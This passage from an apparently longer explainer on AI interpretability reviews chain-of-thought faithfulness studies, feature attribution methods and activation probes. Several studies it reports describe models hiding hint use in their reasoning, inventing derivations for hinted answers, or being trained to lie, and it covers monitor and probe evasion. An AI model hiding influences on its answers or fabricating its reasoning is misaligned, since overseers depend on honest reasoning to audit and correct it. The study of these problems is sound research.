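Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short text has to leave out most of a computation. When they allowed models to generate more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the reasoning steps that lead to the answer. Those steps may then fairly describe part of the mechanism.

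This objection is a good reason not to dismiss a whole account over one omission, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which inputs the model used. If a postcode determined the loan decision and the account discusses only debts, the applicant has received a wrong answer to that question, even if every sentence about the debts describes a step the model really took.

### When the model has to write its reasoning down

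A more hopeful reply is that hint tests use influences that are too easy to hide, because a model can copy a hinted answer in a single forward pass. If following the hint took a long calculation, the model would have to write the calculation down, and a reader could see it. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues found evidence for this in Google's Gemini models.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag next to a science question. The complex hint gave a rule, usually some arithmetic, from which the model had to work out the wrong answer. They counted how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for OpenAI's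 GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell to 5 points for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints, but almost always mentioned them.

The experiment can't show why hidden use declined. Some models may have been unable to work out the complex hint, while others may have become less willing to follow it once they had to write it out. The protection also depends on the model. Most of the eleven needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 points. As models learn to do more in a single pass, they will need to write less down.

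Models often wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have followed it silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training instilled this habit and that further training could remove it. They saw something like this in successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an openly published model. After training on example responses, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and openly switched to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which used preferences between pairs of responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to invent a derivation of the hinted answer and present it as its own.

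Even when a model can't answer without written reasoning, the text can omit something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B patient records and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They concentrated on cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning could not have been a justification for an answer it already had. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and generated the responses again. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it. If the fact helps, then at least

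R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses with the fact must have depended on it, assuming that the model gets there without the fact's help no more often than p₀. If the shares were 50% and 40%, for instance, R would be 20%.

R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues also took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and added the fact to the record just as the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, even though the model did not present the fact as a reason there.

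The two studies are compatible, because using an arithmetic hint takes several visible steps of its own, while a patient's sex can influence steps that are about something else. Similarly, an applicant's postcode might lead the bank's model to call a debt ratio of 42% "worrying" instead of "manageable". The calculation of the ratio would be real and necessary, but the postcode would not appear in the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be reliable only for influences that need many consecutive steps of their own. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

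There is some evidence of the same problem in a much more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when nobody asks it to hide anything. This is mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long, but it remains in a test involving patients' opinions about health questions. The opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent reasons for them. Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinions more often than Sol's did. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

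### Training models to describe themselves

Different training might tie a model's explanations to its computation even if ordinary training does not. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) leave the original model unchanged, run thousands of experiments on it, and train a copy to predict the results in words. They then check the copy's predictions against experiments not used in its training. This is an agreement test in which the explanation is the model's own report.

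One kind of experiment removes a hint from a multiple-choice question. The copy has to predict whether the original model's answer will change, and to what. Another replaces some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and the copy has to predict whether the output changes from France to Italy. The original model in the main tests was Qwen3-8B, but Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same results.

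| Model making the prediction | Fully correct, hint removed | Fully correct, activations replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The last row shows that simply asking the model achieves little. The untrained model predicted a change for only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that about half the answers would change.

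Li and colleagues think the copy does better because it has privileged access to its own internals. A third task suggests a simpler reason. The explainer receives a feature from inside Llama-3.1-8B and has to describe the kind of text that activates it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, scored 77. Explainers seem to do better when their activations are similar to those of the model under study, as Li and colleagues also find, and a different model can have similar activations too.

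More than a third of the predictions about replaced activations were wrong in some respect. The hints were plain ones like "Hint: A", and success with those doesn't show that a model could report the influence of a patient's sex. The feature descriptions used in training came from other interpretability tools, so the copy can learn their mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to other questions, such as which training examples influenced an answer, but warn that in high-stakes settings people must always check the reports with more rigorous methods.

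### Using a written account

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people keep using a model's written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but test it before relying on it as an explanation and publish the results. Which test to run depends on the kind of reason someone needs.

A justification requires no knowledge of the model. The clerk can recalculate the 45% and compare it with the bank's lending policy.

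For input evidence, the clerk should change the suspected input and run the model again. Because language models' answers vary from run to run, the clerk should submit the application perhaps 200 times with the real postcode and 200 times with another realistic postcode, rather than a blank, then compare the refusal rates. A mention of the postcode in the model's reasoning is a good reason to run this test, but the test is still worth running without one. A difference in the rates shows that the postcode influences decisions on this application, but not that it caused one particular refusal.

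To find out whether the written steps helped produce the decision, the clerk needs the full reasoning and a way to feed an edited version back to the model, which many commercial services don't offer. The clerk can first ask for a decision with no reasoning. If the decision is usually the same, the model may not have needed the text. The clerk can then change the 45% to 25%, delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model still refuses the loan, the decision probably didn't rest on that figure. If it now approves the loan, the figure mattered, but the postcode may have mattered too.

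## Finding which parts of the input mattered

A clerk who suspects that a postcode influenced a loan decision can change the postcode and run the model again. A clerk with no particular suspicion would have to test every part of the application, and also combinations of parts, because inputs can act together. A text of 20 tokens, each of which can be present or absent, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions. Running the model on all of them would take about three hours at a hundredth of a second each, but a text of 100 tokens has more than 10³⁰ versions. Even complete results would need summarizing to serve as an explanation, because nobody can read a million outputs.

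Feature attribution methods use far fewer runs and reduce the results to one score for each part of the input. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map, over the picture. The methods measure different things, and people often take the scores to measure something they don't.

### Four kinds of score

Let f(x) be the network's score for some output, given inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Let the baseline x̄ be the reference input that represents the absence of information.

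Gradient saliency is the rate at which the output changes with each input:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all the inputs, so this method takes very little compute. But the effect of a tiny change can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose a bank's score rises with income up to a limit and then stays flat. For an applicant well above the limit, the gradient for income is zero, although losing all their income would ruin the application.

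Removal, also called occlusion or leave-one-out, replaces one input with its baseline value and measures the drop in the output:

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x̄ᵢ)

For 20 tokens this takes 21 runs.

Integrated gradients move all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their real values, and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

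Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The applicant's high income now gets credit, because the line crosses the range in which income still affects the output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a few dozen steps or fewer.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine switching the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

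φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that doesn't contain i, p is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their real values. An exact calculation generally needs all 2ᵖ versions of the input. SHAP, a popular family of methods, therefore usually uses a sample of the sets. It also averages over many baselines, often taken from the training data.

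### Two banks with the same scores

Suppose a bank approves only applicants who have both a salary and savings. Its model is f = x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the applicant has a salary and otherwise 0, and x₂ is the same for savings. The applicant whose approval we want to explain has both, and the baseline is an applicant with neither.

The gradient for salary is x₂, which is 1, and the gradient for savings is also 1. Removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so removal also gives (1, 1). For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α along the line, so the gradient for each is α, which averages ½. For Shapley values, the input added first changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1, so each input averages ½ over the two orders.

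A second bank approves anyone who has a salary or savings or both, so its model is f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. The same applicant gets these scores:

| Method | Bank that requires both | Bank that requires either |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Removal | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removal measures how the score would change if the applicant lost one thing and kept the other. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. That difference is 1 at both banks, and salary and savings contribute equally to it, so each gets ½. But an applicant who sees (½, ½) can't tell whether it would be safe to spend the savings. Removal can also mislead. At the second bank, it gives salary and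 savings scores of zero, which might suggest that neither mattered, although losing both would lead to rejection.

Deleting one word at a time can miss words that matter when another word is enough to produce the same decision. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of decision models, measured this problem by planting secret code words, such as "velvet" and "cobalt", that triggered the decision "immediate". When the decision required two code words, removal always ranked those two highest. When either was enough, deleting one left the probability of "immediate" at 97% or more, and only 71% of the words that removal ranked in the top two were code words, compared with 89% for LIME. With three interchangeable code words, these figures fell to 64% for removal and 57% for LIME.

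### A theorem about nearby changes

Integrated gradients and SHAP share two properties that make them look trustworthy. They are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − f(x̄)

With several baselines, the last term is an average. They are also linear, so if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that any method with both properties can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to nearby changes.

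A single input is enough to see why. Suppose a bank's score depends on the size of the loan requested and is highest for a loan of 1 unit:

f(x) = 1 − |x − 1|

An applicant asks for a loan of 2 units, and the baseline is a request for 0. Since f(2) = f(0) = 0, the attribution must be zero by completeness. Asking for 1.5 units would raise the score to 0.5, but the applicant might conclude from the zero attribution that the size of the loan doesn't matter.

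A model that gives every request a score of zero has the same attribution, and in that model the size doesn't matter. The upside-down model |x − 1| − 1 also has the same attribution, but there a request of 1.5 would lower the score to −0.5. The attribution can't distinguish these three models because it depends only on the outputs at 0 and 2. The gradient at 2 does distinguish them, with values of −1, 0 and 1, but it is reliable only for small enough changes. In the first model, extrapolating from it gives a score of 2 for a request of 0, when the true score is 0.

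The general proof follows the same plan. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution you like, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting what the model does further away. Suppose someone has to decide from the scores alone whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let specificity be the chance of a correct verdict on a rising model and sensitivity the chance of a correct verdict on a falling one, each for the model of its kind that is hardest to judge. Then

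specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two chances add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin, with ½ for each, does just as well.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline reaches beyond the range of changes the user cares about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent, but the two banks show the same ambiguity with on/off inputs.

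The theorem concerns the worst possible model, which training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then varied features by up to 10% of their range and observed whether the output rose or fell and whether it was unusually sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results at close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance. The image test was harsh because it scored individual pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a heatmap.

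People do use complete methods to predict the effects of changes, although the mathematics was arguably never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results. That conclusion may be correct, but the theorem means that the scores alone could not establish it.

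### Testing the change directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what you want to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to test it. The applicant who wants to know what would happen with a loan of 1.5 units instead of 2 needs only one extra run. Broader questions need more. Suppose ten pixels of an X-ray contain a watermark, and a hospital wants to know whether changing their values by up to 5% can move the network's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs on random variations would detect more than 90% of the networks that are sensitive to the watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. By the same reasoning, a single pixel would need fewer than a dozen.

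This approach works only if the user can say which change matters. Attribution scores can still suggest where to start, but a low score isn't a good reason to skip a test.

### What counts as absent

Removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all depend on the baseline. For the bank that requires both a salary and savings, integrated gradients and Shapley values give salary and savings ½ each when the baseline is an applicant with neither. When the baseline is an applicant with a salary but no savings, they give salary 0 and savings 1. Both attributions are correct, since only the savings make a difference when compared with someone who also has a salary.

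The formula for integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, the difference between an input and its baseline, so any input that equals its baseline scores zero. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels always score zero, even if the network recognizes a magpie by its black feathers. Bilodeau and colleagues found in their experiments that setting every feature to its lowest value generally worked better than setting it to zero. They add that no one can know the right baseline in advance without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

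A baseline can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Removal then fails the validity test of Madsen and colleagues, who give zero vectors and random tokens as common examples. Integrated gradients adds another difficulty because most points on the line between the baseline and the input are mixtures, such as half a person's salary with half their savings. SHAP can combine one person's age with another's work history and so run the network on a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience.

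Different ways of removing a word from a text can give different results. Deleting the word moves all the later words forward. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes leaving the word in place but stopping the rest of the model from attending to it, which keeps the positions unchanged. However, most language models were not trained on text with words hidden this way. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by training their model on partly masked text from the start.

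### Scrambling the network

Researchers long judged attribution methods partly by whether their heatmaps looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this could be misleading. Some heatmaps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network.

One test of a heatmap method is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recompute the heatmaps. If a heatmap barely changes when the network has lost everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. When researchers ran this test, heatmaps from plain gradients changed substantially, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed.

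The integrated gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after most of an image network's weights were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the image remains visible whatever the weights are. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a person might easily have accepted the heatmap as an explanation.

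Later work weakened the case for ranking methods by these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network may respond to it, and a good heatmap of a trained network should highlight it too. They designed tasks without this flaw, including one in which each image paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so guided backpropagation now passed.

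Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. It gives heatmaps higher scores the more they change, and random noise changes most, so an uninformative method can get an excellent score. Also, randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network's output still won't depend on it, and a faithful heatmap should still leave it blank. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that let signals bypass some layers, randomizing one layer often left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than gradients or integrated gradients.

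*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats passing these tests as necessary, though not sufficient, for an explanation. Requiring a pass on a single dataset is too strict, given the example of the digits. A failure is a good reason to investigate a method, but the heatmap might have stayed the same because the image or the lower layers limited how much it could change.

### Scores for language models

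Most recent evaluations on language models remove or keep the highest-scoring words and measure how the output changes. This is closer to what users want to know, but it is easy to get wrong. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and counts the scores as faithful if the output stays close to the original. On film reviews, random scores came second out of eight methods, behind only Huang and Chan's own method. They ranked so high because they were higher on average, so the test kept more of the review, about 80 words compared with about 18 for integrated gradients.

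Huang and Chan corrected this by raising every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen for each method so that the average chance of keeping a word is the same:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words and π is the target. They repeated the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, on five datasets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Random scores now came last on average at choosing words to keep, but no method was clearly best. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words remained. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need the surrounding words or because the methods rank the most important words incorrectly.

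When the test removed high-scoring words instead of keeping them, the results were worse. Averaged over the datasets, random scores beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. One reason may be that, in a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive", several methods tended to highlight "positive" and miss the words that reversed its meaning. Scores for single words work poorly on such phrases for much the same reason that they work poorly for the bank that requires both a salary and savings.

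Integrated gradients have a particular problem with text. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the word "Columbia" should have settled a language model's prediction, but integrated gradients gave far more credit to words near the start of the text. Partway along the line from the baseline, the highest score often went to a word such as "and". The paper concludes that the method can work well when the line stays within input that resembles the model's training data, but performs poorly on language models. This fits the worry about baselines, since a point halfway between a vector of zeros and the vector for "Columbia" doesn't represent any word.

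A word in the prompt can also influence a language model's answer indirectly, through text the model generates before the answer. For example, a postcode might lead the model to call a debt "worrying", and that word might then affect the answer. A score computed only for the final token could miss the postcode's influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces both direct influence from the prompt and influence that passes through the generated text. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two question sets, by 11% on average. The comparisons were removal tests, so they share the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the consistent advantage suggests that direct scores miss part of the influence.

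Attribution scores are also bad at locating something missing from the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP, integrated gradients and simpler methods to features inside a language model, using pairs of texts that differed only in a small change of sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, attribution scored 0.79 at locating sentiment that the researchers had inserted but only 0.52 at locating deletions. Similarly, if the bank refused an applicant for lack of a guarantor, there would be no word in the application to highlight. Xie and Al-Moubayed also warn against treating agreement between attribution methods as a substitute for an intervention. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree perfectly about the two banks, but neither shows which bank requires both.

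### From the network to the world

Scientists increasingly use attributions to learn about what a network predicts, such as a disease, and not just about the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that however accurately the network predicts the disease, and however faithfully the explanation identifies what the network relies on, it doesn't follow that the explanation reveals something about the disease.

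DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that had learned to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays and did well on images held back from training. Heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. To confirm that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers indicated the source, which in turn predicted the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

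The heatmaps were faithful throughout and helped expose the shortcut, but they did not distinguish the markers from genuine signs of disease. To tell them apart, the researchers needed to know where the images had come from and what radiologists look for.

Testing a network on images from new hospitals can't expose every shortcut. If sick patients lie differently on the table everywhere doctors collect images, a network that relies on posture will make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and new data won't distinguish them. An image of a sick patient lying in a healthy patient's posture would, but the data contain no such image. Researchers have to edit an image or find a ward where everyone lies the same way, and either approach requires some idea of what is disease and what is posture.

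Oh and Jin imagine a network that is right about every possible patient and uses no shortcut. Its internal steps could still be quite different from those of the disease, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. In practice, equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input, which is a further warning sign.

One reply is to build known causes into the network before training, so that it can represent only mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a network could describe the world correctly. But only the part that the designers assumed is sure to be correct, and the network may still carry out each step in its own way.

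They do not object to using networks for prediction, where accuracy is enough, or to treating an attribution as a hypothesis. If a heatmap repeatedly highlights a part of the lung that doctors had ignored, that may be worth investigating, but the evidence has to come from patients and existing medical knowledge of the disease.

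## Finding what the network represents inside

An attribution score can show that a postcode affected a loan decision, but not what the network inferred from it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank's language model has inferred that an applicant lives in a poor area. If it has, that information is in the model's activations, but these are unlabelled. The auditor therefore collects applications from areas known to be poor or well off, records the activations for each one, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart.

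### Fitting a probe

A probe usually reads the activations at one layer and one position in the text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no properties, including whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They used the layer where probes worked best and the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.

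Most probes are linear. For a list of activations h, the probe estimates the probability of the property as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe adjusts w and b but leaves the network alone. The auditor splits the labelled examples into three groups, one to fit the probe, one to choose its settings and one to test it.

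The test cases must not share details with the training cases that would let the probe rely on memory. If the same postcodes appear in both, the probe can memorise which ones are poor. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used probes to detect whether a model learned about someone early or late in training, and avoided this problem by testing the probes only on people not used to train them.

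Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost completely backwards.

Simple probes are hard to beat. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with probes built on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features without using labels. Adding autoencoder probes to the methods a researcher could choose from slightly lowered average performance, and it brought no average gain when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. Plain linear probes also usually did better when the test data differed from the training data, for instance because it was in another language.

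### A property the network does not use

Suppose the bank's network ends in a state of two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The first is the applicant's estimated ability to repay, and the second is 1 if the applicant lives in a poor area and 0 otherwise. The output depends only on the first:

ŷ = h₁

| Applicant's area | State (h₁, h₂) | Output | Output with h₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
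| Well off | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Poor | (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Well off | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A probe with weights (0, 1) identifies the area perfectly. But deleting h₂ changes no decisions, so an auditor who concluded from the probe that the bank penalises poor areas would be wrong.

Trained networks store properties that their task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Guessing would give 50%.

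Much of this information came from outside the task, because the networks started with word vectors trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both were still above chance, and they were about the same whether or not the task involved tense. In an artificial task, networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance, although it was noise. Smaller networks retained less information about the "c".

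A language model's answers can also fail to reflect information that a probe can read from its activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports this for yes-or-no questions about the direction of causation between two things.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A flexible enough probe can learn almost anything from activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

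selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task but was far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer a linear probe when the two perform alike. Selectivity also complicated a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because it makes each word's identity easier to read.

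*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags are a poor comparison. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, which includes both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how much effort it takes to extract them.

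Researchers have recently adapted the control to the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

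High selectivity is evidence against memorisation, but a probe that reads something correlated with the target property can also be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates what selectivity shows when it says that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

### What the labels stand for

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an unusually clean example. A language model is given a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report the true value to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Training with rewards produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies to read the true value had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. One could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

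The labels allow a simpler explanation. With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training examples can't determine which one the probe reads. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that reads the prescribed answer will rank the true values backwards, and its AUROCs for the two properties must add up to 1. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 on the same activations. This shows that the truth was still readable, though perhaps only as a leftover copy of the prompt. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the second probe's training set was larger and included labelled conversations with rivals.

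Messier versions of this problem affect probes meant for safety. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets, but on a new set of harmful requests, the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-70B fell from 99.6% to 13.0%. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets.

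Wang and colleagues then rewrote harmful requests to make them harmless without changing their form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 79% of the rewritten requests from one dataset, but only 4% after they were paraphrased to change their form as well. The harmful and harmless training examples had come from different datasets with different styles, much like the Covid X-rays. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on phrasing, but the models may still represent harmfulness, and a probe trained on better data might find it.

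More varied training data did help in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026). Probes on Google's Gemma 3 models detected whether the model had instructions to lie, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Asking for answers in styles such as pirate speech or slang reduced the probes on the largest model to chance. After training that included four of the eight styles, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the other four.

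Even the improved probes may not detect lying. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite its instructions, and Kumar's original probes scored these as highly as the successful lies. They apparently detected the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it. They also transferred badly between kinds of deception. On the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of only 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs.

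### Probes as detectors

A probe that catches dangerous requests can be useful without explaining the model's behavior, so its developers may not care whether the model uses the same information. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a separate language model given the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because Gemini already computes the activations they use. Google has since deployed such probes.

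Detectors still fail when the data change. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts but 99.13% in very long ones. Averaging dilutes a short passage, so if 100 tokens score 1 and the other 999,900 score 0, the average is 0.0001. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed only 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts, without having trained on any, but it missed 42.46% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. The researchers got the lowest error by sending a language model the 8% of requests on which the probe was least certain, although the margins of error were wide.

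These results justify saying that a given probe with a given threshold misses a certain share of attacks in data like the test data, but not that Gemini recognises an attack or refuses a request because of what the probe detects. Likewise, the bank could use a probe to select loan applications for a second look by a clerk, as long as it kept checking the error rate, but it couldn't give an applicant the probe's output as the model's reason for a refusal.

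### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations, let the network finish its computation and see whether the output changes. The simplest way is to delete the direction the probe reads. If w has length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (w · h)w

For the bank's network, w is (0, 1) and the edited state is (h₁, 0).

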